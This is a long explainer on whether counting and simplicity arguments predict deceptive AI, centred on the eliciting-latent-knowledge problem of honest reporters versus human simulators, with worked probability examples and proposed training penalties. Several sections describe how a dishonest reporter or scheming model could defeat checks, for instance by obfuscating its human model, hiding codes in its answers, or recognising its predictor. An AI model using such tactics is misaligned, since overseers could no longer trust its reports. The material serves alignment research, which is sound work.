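A forum exchange in May 2026 tested this reply on the goals of superintelligent AI. The opening post used Bertrand's paradox to argue that "random" has no meaning until someone describes the sampling process. It compared choosing a measure to choosing a map projection, which affects how large regions look. On a Mercator map, for example, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

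One commenter objected that there is a fact about how AI systems come to have their goals, even if we don't know it. The commenter argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness. The commenter counts measures instead of goals, without showing that the real process resembles most of those measures.

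The author also gave an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that repeatedly produces legs. The author still allowed that counting arguments give some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker when the counted possibilities are less like the way the systems are trained.

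The commenter's reply is also harder to make for reporters than for goals. Friendly goals compete with every other possible goal, so most measures plausibly give them little weight. For reporters, the question is how the honest one compares with simulators in particular. In the table above, the simulators together range from equally likely to four times as likely as the honest reporter. This mildly supports the commenter, but five measures chosen by hand are a poor sample of the reasonable ones, and none is based on how networks learn.

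### What Hubinger and Carlsmith defend

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments about deceptive AI, replied to Belrose and Pope that counting arguments over functions are never sound. He thinks they should instead count algorithms, the procedures that could produce the answers, and many different algorithms can compute the same function.

Hubinger illustrated the mistake with data points that lie on a line. Here the mistake is to count only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points, because a memoriser can do anything between them. A huge number of programs compute the line, because the short program for it leaves plenty of room for comments and other material that doesn't affect the output, and each variation counts separately. Programs that compute the line can therefore outnumber those that memorise the points, so the overfitting parallel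 does not refute the method.

This amounts to weighting functions by the length of their descriptions, which the next section examines. Belrose and Pope answered that the most natural reading of the published argument is about functions, and that results about idealised computer programs may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that there is no airtight proof that deception is likely in networks. The two sides still disagree about which measure to use, but neither defends weighting all functions equally, so neither supports the version of step 3 in the previous section.

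Carlsmith did not rely on equal weights either. *Scheming AIs* calls the argument from numbers the "strict" counting argument, and says it is unclear how to make sense of its inference. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser "hazy" version. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility that training will select one deserves substantial weight without some further account of why it won't. Carlsmith concedes that this argument is "not especially principled".

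Belrose and Pope consider the hazy argument no better than the strict version, because there also seem to be many ways to overfit, yet years of experience have shown that networks mostly don't. But the hazy argument applies only where we have no further reason to expect one outcome over another. We have such a reason for overfitting, because people have tested countless networks on new data. If there is no comparable record of tests that separate honest reporters from simulators, the hazy argument is a fair reason to take simulators seriously, though not to consider them more likely than not.

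### New easy questions don't separate the two reporters

Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise "the way humans want", since it would otherwise have no economic value. This is good evidence for most tasks, but whether it is good evidence for reporters depends on which new questions people have used to check the reporters' answers.

Suppose developers hold back some easy questions during training and use them as a test. A reporter that learned arbitrary answers will fail. The honest reporter and the human simulator will both pass, since they give the same answers to easy questions. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance carries over well to test sets that look fairly different from the training data. But a test distinguishes the two reporters only if it includes questions that the human would get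 wrong and the tester knows the answers to, however different the test looks from the training data.

A small calculation shows what easy tests can do. Let h be the probability of an honest reporter before any answers are checked, m the total probability of all simulators, and r the probability of a reporter that answers each yes/no question at random. Suppose that h + m + r = 1. A random reporter has a 1 in 2^n chance of getting n questions right, while the other two always get easy questions right. After n correct answers, the probability of an honest reporter is

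h / (h + m + r/2^n).

Suppose that h is 1%, m is 4% and r is 95%.

| Easy questions answered correctly | Honest | Simulator | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 50.2% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 78.5% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 80.0% | under 0.01% |

The probability of honesty rises from 1% to 20%, so passing the test is evidence that the reporter isn't answering at random. But a simulator is four times as likely as an honest reporter in every row. With more questions, the probability of honesty approaches but never exceeds h/(h + m).

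Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, derives the same limit in a reply to Huemer. Suppose one hypothesis gives a process a fixed chance of producing A forever, and a rival gives it the same chance until a certain moment, after which the process never produces A again. A long run of A's before that moment makes other hypotheses very improbable, including the one on which every outcome is a coin toss, but leaves the ratio between these two unchanged. If their initial probabilities are s and t, the probability of the first approaches s/(s + t).

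Despite Belrose and Pope's objection, experience with overfitting may help the counting argument. The main obstacle to step 4 was the large number of fitting functions that were neither honest reporters nor simulators. If training reliably avoids those, as that experience suggests, a simulator is more likely than not whenever m is greater than h. Having more simulators adds to m, but how much it adds depends on the probability of each one, which the count doesn't give.

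A comment on Belrose and Pope's post describes a network that learned an orderly but unintended rule. Researchers trained the network to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The equivalent fix for a reporter would be a few correct labels on questions that its labellers get wrong, but the labellers can't supply those labels.

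## If reporters are weighted by simplicity, does their number still matter?

Counting programs instead of functions, as Hubinger proposes, gives simple functions more weight than complicated ones. A large number of simulators can still make simulation likely, but only if each simulator's description isn't much longer than the honest reporter's.

### From counting to description length

Suppose a reporter is a file of 30 bits, and a fair coin decides whether each bit is 0 or 1. There are 2^30 possible files, about a billion, and all are equally likely. Now take a function that needs 20 particular bits at the start of the file, and suppose the computer ignores everything after them. The other 10 bits can be anything, so 2^10 = 1,024 files compute this function. Their share of all files is

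2^10 / 2^30 = 2^-20, or about one in a million.

In general, a function that needs k fixed bits in a file of L bits leaves L − k bits free, and its share is

2^(L−k) / 2^L = 2^-k.

The length of the file cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result. Each additional bit the function requires halves its share.

The computer must be able to detect where a program ends, so no program can be the beginning of another. A function may also have several quite different programs. Its full weight is the sum of their weights, so the shortest program gives only a lower bound on it.

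Hubinger sketched the same derivation in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. His version uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It reads an endless tape on which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ignoring the runs that never finish gives each program a probability. Computer scientists call these probabilities together the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior.

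### How one line outweighs 2^9,000 alternatives

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be in Hubinger's example of points on a line.

Suppose x runs from 1 to 1,000 and each y value takes 10 bits to write down. The training data are 100 points on a line. A program that memorises these points can return anything at the other 900 values of x, so 2^9,000 functions fit the data, and only one of them is the line.

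Suppose any program needs 30 bits of basic instructions. The line needs another 20 bits for its slope and intercept, so its share of all files is 2^-50. A memoriser needs 1,000 bits for its table of training points and 9,000 bits for the remaining values, or 10,030 bits in total. All the memorisers together have a share of

2^9,000 × 2^-10,030 = 2^-1,030.

The line therefore has 2^980 times as much weight as all the memorisers combined. There are 2^9,000 memorisers because 9,000 bits distinguish them, and those bits also make each one 2^9,000 times less likely. The two effects cancel, so the memorisers' combined weight depends only on the number of bits needed for the instructions and the table.

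Weighting by simplicity also cancels the number of arbitrary reporters, which dominated the plain count. Suppose there are 20 hard questions, and these reporters answer the easy questions honestly and the hard ones in some fixed, arbitrary pattern. There are about a million patterns, but each takes 20 bits to specify, which cuts its weight by the same factor. These reporters also need a rule for recognising hard questions. If that rule takes 10 bits, all of them together have only 1/1,024 of the honest reporter's weight.

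Belrose and Pope parodied simplicity arguments in a way that ignores this added complexity. They wrote that a network that overfits could give the same answer to everything outside its training data, and that a constant answer is simpler than a complex pattern. Carlsmith replied in the same comment thread that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple. The program has to contain the behaviour that fits the data, the constant answer and a test for when to switch. But that test might be short. For example, a reporter that changes its behaviour after a certain date wouldn't need many extra bits.

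### One honest reporter against three simulators

Weighting by simplicity thus removes most of the noise, leaving mainly the honest reporter and the simulators. Suppose only four reporters remain, an honest one that needs 20 bits and three simulators that need 23 bits each. The honest reporter's weight is 2^-20 and the simulators' combined weight is 3 × 2^-23, a ratio of 8 to 3. The honest reporter gets 8/11 of the total weight, or about 73%, although it is outnumbered three to one.

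If the honest reporter needs 25 bits instead, the ratio is 1 to 12 and its share drops to 1/13, or about 8%.

| Length of the honest reporter | Length of each simulator | Honest reporter's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 23 bits | 8/11 (73%) |
| 21 bits | 23 bits | 4/7 (57%) |
| 22 bits | 23 bits | 2/5 (40%) |
| 23 bits | 23 bits | 1/4 (25%) |
| 25 bits | 23 bits | 1/13 (8%) |

The plain count gives 25% in every row. Here it is right only when all four reporters are equally long.

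More generally, n simulators of s bits each have a combined weight of

n × 2^-s = 2^-(s − log2 n).

So n equally long variants together weigh as much as one reporter that is log2(n) bits shorter. This advantage is about 1.6 bits for three simulators, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. If the honest reporter is d bits shorter than each simulator, it takes more than 2^d simulators to outweigh it. Nine are enough if the difference is 3 bits, but a difference of 100 bits would require more than 10^30.

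The number of simulators therefore matters only when it is exponential in the difference in length. If each simulator is shorter than the honest reporter, a single one has more weight than the honest reporter, and additional ones only increase the difference in weight.

### When many variants help

The rule applies to the full length of each variant, including the bits that distinguish it from the others. The easiest way of multiplying simulators, letting them guess on questions where humans have no opinion, therefore adds nothing to their total weight. Six such questions gave each simulator 64 versions. If the basic simulator takes 23 bits and its six guesses take another 6, each version takes 29 bits, and the 64 versions together weigh 64 × 2^-29 = 2^-23, the same as the basic simulator alone. A few dozen more questions would produce trillions of versions with the same total weight.

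Variety does help when a group shares a short core and almost any way of completing it works. Hubinger's argument about deceptive AI has this form. It assumes, unrealistically by Hubinger's own account, that aligned and deceptive models have the same world model and search procedure and differ only in their objectives. Specifying the aligned objective takes *a* bits. Specifying that a deceptive model has some long-term objective takes *l* bits, and specifying which one takes *b* more. If any long-term objective will do, the *b* bits can take any value, so deceptive models together have weight 2^-*l*. They outweigh the aligned model when *l* is less than *a*, even if every complete deceptive objective is longer than the aligned one.

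For example, let a be 25, l be 20 and b be 10. Each deceptive objective then takes 30 bits, so it has 1/32 of the aligned objective's weight. But there are 1,024 deceptive objectives, so together they have 32 times the aligned objective's weight.

In a similar argument for reporters, 20 bits would suffice for "work out what some observer would believe" and 10 more would choose the observer. An honest reporter of 25 bits would then lose by the same margin, provided that *every* choice of observer fits the labels. This condition is strong because many conceivable observers would get some easy questions wrong, and many settings of those 10 bits might not describe an observer at all. If only one setting in 64 works, 16 simulators remain, with a combined weight of 2^-26, half that of the honest reporter.

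If simulators also differ in length, the labels affect more than the count. Suppose the four observers from the earlier example take 23, 26, 30 and 34 bits to simulate, from the careless observer to the best inference humans could understand, and the honest reporter takes 25 bits.

| Simulators that fit the labels | Honest reporter's share |
|---|---|
| All four | 18% |
| All except the careless observer | 65% |
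| Only the observer with AI help and the best inference | 97% |
| Only the best inference | 99.8% |

Excluding the careless observer leaves three of the four simulators but removes most of the simulators' total weight, because that observer was the simplest. This result depends on more capable observers taking longer to describe. But a general instruction to reason as well as possible could be shorter than a list of one person's blind spots, and then better labels would help much less.

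### How strong is the preference for simplicity?

All these figures assume that each extra bit halves a reporter's weight. Carlsmith discusses two reasons gradient descent might favour simple algorithms, and these reasons suggest preferences of very different strengths.

One reason training might favor simple algorithms is that they use fewer of the network's parameters, which leaves more for other tasks and so raises the network's reward. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason but expects it to free very few parameters. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, an efficient code needs about 50 bits on average to specify one. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

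The other possibility is that random starting weights are already more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. If each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, a difference of 50 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^15. That difference could then be decisive, although it could be negligible on the first account.

The number of reporters matters more when the preference for simplicity is weak. Suppose each extra bit lowers a reporter's weight by only 1%. In the example with three simulators, an honest reporter of 20 bits then gets 25.6% of the total weight, and one of 25 bits gets 24.6%. Both are close to the 25% that a plain count gives.

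But a preference this weak can't by itself explain why networks generalise. In the line example, each additional free bit would double the number of memorisers and reduce the weight of each by only 1%, so memorisers would again have most of the total weight. The preference has to be strong enough to offset that doubling. A supporter of the plain count would have to explain why training strongly disfavours arbitrary answers but is almost neutral between honest reporters and simulators of different lengths.

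### Is this still a counting argument?

One commenter in the thread called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", and compared a long list of possible goals, such as "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS", with the single entry "The goal is HELPFULNESS". From the counting perspective, the list has more entries. Simplicity describes the same set of files by the unfinished phrase "The goal is", which is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness" and can be completed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory.

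Another commenter asked what counting the options adds once they have different weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours probably will too, but this follows only if every ticket has the same chance. The commenter contrasted this with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone who has seen the tosses can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

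One reply is that we can still count if we multiply each number by the relevant probability, and that every counting argument needs some measure anyway. But by that definition, almost any calculation with probabilities is a counting argument.

Belrose and Hubinger had a related disagreement about whether the universal prior is indifferent. Belrose objected that it isn't, since it gives exponentially more probability to shorter programs. Hubinger answered that the indifference is over the bits on the tape, and that the preference for short programs follows from it. Belrose knew the derivation but still didn't think "indifference" was the right word. Both were describing the same distribution, which treats all tapes alike but programs very unequally. This is another case of the regrouping problem in Bertrand's paradox. Someone still has to justify treating tapes, rather than programs or functions,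 as the equally likely cases.

The arithmetic supports the commenter who equated the two perspectives. It also means that number and simplicity aren't independent evidence. A simulator's 64 versions at 29 bits each have the same total weight as their 23-bit common core, so giving the core extra credit for having 64 versions would count the same bits twice.

Carlsmith warns against a similar confusion, calling a hypothesis "simple" just because it has a high prior probability. In a town where half the people are men and everyone is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Likewise, "training produces a simulator" could be simple in this sense because there are many simulators, even if every simulator is a long and complicated program. Carlsmith thinks the strongest form of the counting argument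 doesn't depend on simplicity. But then the argument needs another reason to give simulators most of the probability.

### From Turing machines to networks

Description length also depends on the language. Any universal machine can imitate any other given the right prefix, so switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant. Writers often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith says it isn't clear when that is safe. Ignoring it clearly isn't safe in the example with three simulators, where adding 5 bits to the honest reporter's description reduces its share from 73% to 8%. The prefix that lets one machine imitate another could easily be longer than 5 bits.

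Hubinger accepts that someone has to choose the machine and suggests one whose simplicity ranking generalises about as well as real networks do. This constraint is reasonable, but many machines could satisfy it and still differ in which reporter is shorter.

In the thread, Belrose had doubts about applying such results to networks because deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs or circuits of varying length. Belrose considered an obviously incorrect formalism much worse than none, and pointed to existing mathematical work on how networks generalise.

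Hubinger replied that the criticism had never depended on Turing machines. Hubinger agreed that description length is a badly wrong model of networks in some respects, and said that any consistent formalism would be acceptable as long as it predicted generalisation. The purpose of the formalism, in Hubinger's view, was to prevent mistakes in reasoning, much as a proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows without testing the assumptions. Hubinger also said that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size would be trivial, and Belrose asked for an example.

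In the calculation with 30-bit files, every file has the same size, yet a function that needs k bits still gets a share of 2^-k. So a fixed size doesn't by itself defeat the argument. The assumption that the computer ignores the unused bits is harder to transfer to a network. Most of a network's weights can affect the output, and setting the supposedly spare ones at random may ruin the answers.

Hubinger's demand for consistency doesn't quite answer Belrose and Pope either. Their count of functions does correspond to a well-defined mathematical object, which Hubinger had denied. The addition problems and their possible answers are finite, so a uniform distribution over the functions from problems to answers is well defined, though it makes terrible predictions about networks.

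A more realistic version would count weight settings. Belrose thinks the correct measure is the distribution developers actually draw the starting weights from, and wouldn't call that a counting argument, because it doesn't use the principle of indifference. Hubinger was happy to count in weight space but didn't think anyone understood that space well enough to do it effectively.

Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger welcomed it as "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but said it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose replied that nobody seemed to have published such an argument. Since early in this debate, researchers have been able to sample networks and measure which functions they compute, but measurements on small tasks still have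 to be connected to reporters.

Hubinger also remarked that most of his published formal analysis of this kind was about the human imitator (the human simulator) and the direct translator (the honest reporter), not deceptive AI, because comparing those two reporters is a substantially more tractable problem.

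## Do simplicity, speed and circuit size favour the honest reporter?

One reason this comparison is more tractable is that it is fairly clear what machinery each of the two reporters needs. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would fall more heavily on the human simulator. They would train the reporter to minimise

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that determines how much the penalty matters. If the labels contain no errors, the first term is zero for both reporters, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total.

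The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers only training strategies that depend on an agent's behaviour. It does not apply to the penalties, which depend on a reporter's parameters or computation instead of its answers.

### Translation can outgrow a model of a person

The first candidate is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator needs a full model of how a person thinks the world works, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. An honest reporter needs only a kind of dictionary that defines each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The dictionary seems simpler because it can leave out how the concepts relate to one another. Developers could widen this gap in complexity by training a reporter for a single question. The honest reporter would then need only a few entries, while the simulator would still need most of the human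 model.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, but the dictionary may have to grow. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translation may be short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

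In the Game of Life version of the problem, Christiano and colleagues describe how the length of each reporter grows. The honest reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length is proportional to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how objects look and behave from a distance, for instance that one kind moves diagonally at speed 1, so its length grows more slowly than the number of cells.

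As a made-up example, suppose the patterns contain n cells in total, translation takes n bits and simulation takes 50√n bits. With 400 cells, translation takes 400 bits and simulation takes 1,000. With 10,000 cells, translation takes 10,000 bits and simulation takes 5,000. The two are equal at 2,500 cells.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow.

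The simulator could also be shorter than this comparison implies, because it could reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because a method that blocked the reuse would not stop a reporter from learning its own model of people. But the possibility matters a lot for estimating what training will produce. The relevant length is what each reporter has to add to the predictor, and a simulator that reuses the predictor's model may have to add very little.

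### Charging for computation

Speed looks more likely to favour the honest reporter. The simulator has to run inference through the human's whole model to answer even one question, whereas the honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed.

This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is large enough. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, an honest answer may require consulting a great many of them. But exact inference is infeasible even in the human's model, so a simulator can keep improving its answers by computing for longer. The honest reporter avoids computation by reusing the predictor's inference, and the amount it avoids may grow as predictors become more powerful.

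Whether the saving affects training depends on the training questions. If a modest, fixed amount of inference is enough to answer them all, the simulator's computation stays constant and a large predictor again makes translation slower. Harder questions don't automatically help, since both reporters could fail to decode an encrypted message. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to produce such questions, but they couldn't rule out a suitable dataset, and they found this approach more hopeful than the ones before it.

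A refinement also penalises the reporter for the computation the predictor does to produce whatever the reporter reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rest of the footage, because what a person watching would believe depends on whether the rip shows. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

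The hybrid reporter in the earlier rigged-camera example defeats this penalty. It answers "yes" as soon as the camera is rigged, so it uses less computation than a reporter that waits to find out the truth. The penalty favours such shortcuts if they ever save time in training without causing a wrong answer.

### Tying the reporter to one predictor

An honest reporter depends on details of its predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. That check would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human-simulating reporter needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

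This penalty is not entirely arbitrary. A dictionary between two languages contains a lot of information about both. Similarly, someone who has the honest reporter and knows how humans think needs less additional information to reconstruct the predictor, which partly offsets the bits used for translation. In practice, an algorithm would search for a simpler predictor with which the reporter still gave plausible answers. The simpler that predictor was, the less credit the reporter would get.

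A simulator can cheat by storing a description of the correct predictor and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other, so that it works with exactly one predictor. The description may be short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws govern a huge number of atoms. Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton pointed out an even simpler method, which is to store only the correct predictor's size and give nonsense answers whenever the connected predictor is smaller.

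### Checking answers against each other

The last penalty in the 2021 report compares answers across many situations. Answers that are plausible individually can form an implausible pattern, as in one of the report's examples.

Suppose the vault's plan includes a step that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera, such as reading the same memory location over and over. The predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1%. A person who doesn't understand the step puts both at 1%. The predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. When it does look safe, the simulated person finds tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and almost never believes in both.

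| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |
| Honest reporter | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety are strongly negatively correlated, although nothing in the vault connects them that way. Trainers could penalise such correlations.

In complexity theory, a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two powerful witnesses separately than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the examiner asked the other. Similarly, honesty may be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent when it has no information about which other situations the trainers will compare.

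But a dishonest reporter could start from the simulated answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust the answers to remove them. To do so, it must find out where the human's model is wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way that takes less computation. A model only twice the size of the human's might reveal many of the errors, and if the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the human's model, running this intermediate model repeatedly takes comparatively little computation. They describe this argument as far from watertight.

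Hubinger and Woolverton are less optimistic about consistency checks. They think a reporter could simulate people on the questions people can answer and invent the simplest consistent world for everything else. They still expect the checks to help somewhat, because inventing a world is extra work that the honest reporter doesn't have to do.

### Hubinger on speed priors

Hubinger has also examined speed more generally. A speed prior gives more probability to programs or circuits that need less computation, whether measured by running time, number of logic gates or circuit depth.

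One argument in the honest reporter's favour is that it reuses the predictor's inference. Hubinger adds that a preference for speed might discourage deceptive AI systems, because they have to work out that cooperating serves their plans before they cooperate. However, a system with memory could store that conclusion. Human brains are some evidence that a preference for speed is compatible with learning well, since they have a lot of memory but do sequential computation slowly.

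The main argument against favouring speed is that a strong enough preference for it leads to a lookup table, which stores the training answers and computes almost nothing. Speed priors also favour shortcuts that work only on the training data. Hubinger's example is a program that predicts how balls bounce around a box. If each ball mostly hits its neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours, and it fails once the balls mix.

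Penalising length as well as time can avoid the lookup table, but the honest reporter's speed then has to outweigh the extra length of its description. Suppose each reporter's score is its length in bits plus μ times its running time, where μ is the weight given to time and the lowest score wins. In this invented example, the honest reporter is 300 bits long and takes 20 units of time, the simulator is 200 bits long and takes 100, and the lookup table is 1,000 bits long and takes 1.

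| Price of time, μ | Honest reporter | Simulator | Lookup table | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 300 | 1,001 | Simulator |
| 10 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,010 | Honest reporter |
| 50 | 1,300 | 5,200 | 1,050 | Lookup table |

Values of μ between 1.25 and about 37 favour the honest reporter. If translation takes 2,000 bits instead of 300, no value of μ favours it. Values below about 8 then favour the simulator, and higher values favour the lookup table. So rewarding speed can make up for a moderately long translation, but only if developers choose a suitable μ, and there may not be one.

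A commenter objected that lookup tables aren't always fastest. If speed is measured by circuit depth, a table with n entries needs a depth of about log n, while a circuit that checks whether a number is odd needs only constant depth. Hubinger replied that the problem remains for realistic tasks, because they need deeper circuits than a table does.

Using circuit size removes the need to choose μ, because the number of gates measures both computation and, roughly, description length. Hubinger knew of no particular reason why this way of weighing the two should favour honesty, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

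Favouring speed has two further problems. A speed prior may be bad at finding the known laws of physics, which are short but take a lot of computation to simulate. A fast reporter might also search for algorithms itself. The quickest search stops at an algorithm that is easy to find, probably a simple one, so the preference for speed would not carry over to the algorithm that answers the questions. Hubinger doubts that speed alone can solve the problem but thinks a stronger preference for it would probably increase safety, though it might reduce performance.

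### The circuit distillation prior

Hubinger and Woolverton's own proposal combines circuit size with a repaired version of the penalty on working with many predictors. Call the predictor M, the honest reporter f+ and the simulator f−. Let c be circuit size, so that a circuit of size c has probability 2^−c before anyone looks at the data. The circuit distillation prior gives a reporter f a weight proportional to the product of four factors:

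1. p(f) = 2^−c(f), which favours small reporters.
2. 1 if f answers every training question correctly when connected to M, and 0 otherwise.
3. 1 if f passes the consistency checks, and 0 otherwise.
4. p(M′ = M | f answers the training questions correctly when connected to M′).

The fourth factor is the probability of ending up with M if we draw a predictor M′ at random, with small circuits more likely, and redraw until f gives the right answers with M′. This probability is high if f works with few other predictors, and low if f works with many small ones.

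Both reporters pass the second and third tests, if we let the simulator use an invented but consistent world where people have no answer. That leaves the first and fourth factors. Let m(f) be the size of the smallest predictor with which f still answers correctly. The predictors that work with f then have a combined probability of roughly 2^−m(f), and M has a probability of 2^−c(M), so the fourth factor is about 2^−(c(M) − m(f)). Taking logarithms gives an adjusted size for each reporter:

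c\*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − m(f).

The reporter with the smaller adjusted size has more weight.

The simulator gets the footage separately and uses M only for its model of people, H. The smallest predictor that works with it is therefore H, and m(f−) = c(H). The honest reporter doesn't compute the answers itself, so they must already be in the predictor, in the form in which f+ looks for them. Its smallest predictor is M itself, and m(f+) = c(M). The honest reporter has the smaller adjusted size if

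c(f+) − c(M) < c(f−) − c(H).

Write M−H for the predictor without its model of people, with size c(M−H) = c(M) − c(H). The condition becomes

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H).

An ordinary preference for small circuits favours the honest reporter only if c(f+) < c(f−). The new prior can still favour it when it is larger than the simulator by up to the size of everything in the predictor except the model of people.

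Suppose c(f−) = 100, c(H) = 30 and c(M−H) = 50, so that c(M) = 80.

| Reporter | Its own size | Smallest predictor that works | Adjusted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Honest reporter of size 120 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Honest reporter of size 200 | 200 | 80 | 200 |

An honest reporter of size 120 would have less weight than the simulator under the ordinary prior, because 120 is more than 100, but it has more weight here, because 120 is less than 150. The difference of 30 gives it 2^30 times the simulator's weight, so it would take about a billion simulators of the same size to match it. An honest reporter of size 200 exceeds 150 by 50, so a single simulator outweighs it.

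The derivation assumes that f+ does not work with any predictor smaller than M. A smaller predictor might simulate human answers and then translate them back into M's format, but only if the translation took fewer gates than M. Hubinger and Woolverton argue that the honest reporter would probably be favoured even then, because a simulator of comparable accuracy would have to be about as large as M.

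The new prior also prevents two of the cheats that defeated the original penalty. Memorising the predictor's size gains nothing, because about 2^80 circuits have size 80 and knowing the size doesn't identify which one is M. (The approximate formula wrongly rewards this cheat, so Hubinger and Woolverton use the formula only on the assumption that no reporter can measure a predictor's size.) Memorising individual gates doesn't help either. If the simulator checks 20 gates against a stored list, the smallest predictor that works grows from 30 to 50, but the simulator grows from 100 to at least 120, so its adjusted size is still at least 150.

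A more compact test could favour the cheating simulator. If 10 gates were enough to recognise M, the cheating simulator would work only with M, and its size and adjusted size would both be 110, less than the honest reporter's 120. Hubinger and Woolverton think such a test is unlikely to exist, since it would have to identify the whole predictor by examining only a small part of it, but they cannot rule it out.

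They also do not settle how to train a network according to this prior, and accept that it fails when translation is very large compared with the predictor.

### Counterexamples from the prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new approaches to ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had published. The Center then published further counterexamples to the main groups of proposals.

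One group tried to detect the simulator from the human model inside it. They reasoned that if a second model could easily use the reporter's activations to predict human behaviour, the reporter was probably simulating people. A deliberately obfuscated simulator would defeat this test, because its human model would be so scrambled that extracting it would be harder than learning one from scratch. If simulation is much simpler than translation to begin with, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the honest reporter.

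Another group rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Restricting the answers to a few options and checking them for consistency makes this harder. But if tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts open, including whether any tampering occurred, and the reporter could hide the code in its answers about those facts.

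Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond. However, it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores what it represents as something like sentences, adding "not" would barely change its activations but would greatly change the situation they represent, so the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

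Several contestants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Translation might be the simplest option for the weakest predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of making predictions and gives it little weight at first. Translating from the new method requires a whole new dictionary at once, so it may be easier to add a simulator for that part. The reporter would then be honest or not depending on which method produced the information.

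A further idea was to train on labels from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. But training might produce a simulator of an evaluator only somewhat better than the best one in the data, who still misses some tampering. Labelling each answer with the quality of its evaluator prevents this, because the model then has to reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the model may instead learn how labels were produced at each quality level, and behave unpredictably when asked for a level that wasn't in the training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses a similar method to elicit the judgment of an ideal evaluator from language models, so this objection also applies to it.

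Many of the Center's counterexamples, including the obfuscated simulator, share the assumption that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. They show that the proposals fail if the assumption is true, but they are not separate evidence for it. If translating is simpler and faster, the proposals would favour the honest reporter over most of these cheats.

### How large and how foreign is the predictor's model?

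Whether these penalties favour honesty therefore depends on the size of the translation, which depends on how large the predictor's model is and how far its variables are from human concepts. We can't determine that size by listing more reporters of either kind.

Under the circuit distillation prior, a larger predictor also increases c(M−H), the allowance for a larger honest reporter. It is therefore worse for honesty only if translation grows faster than this allowance.

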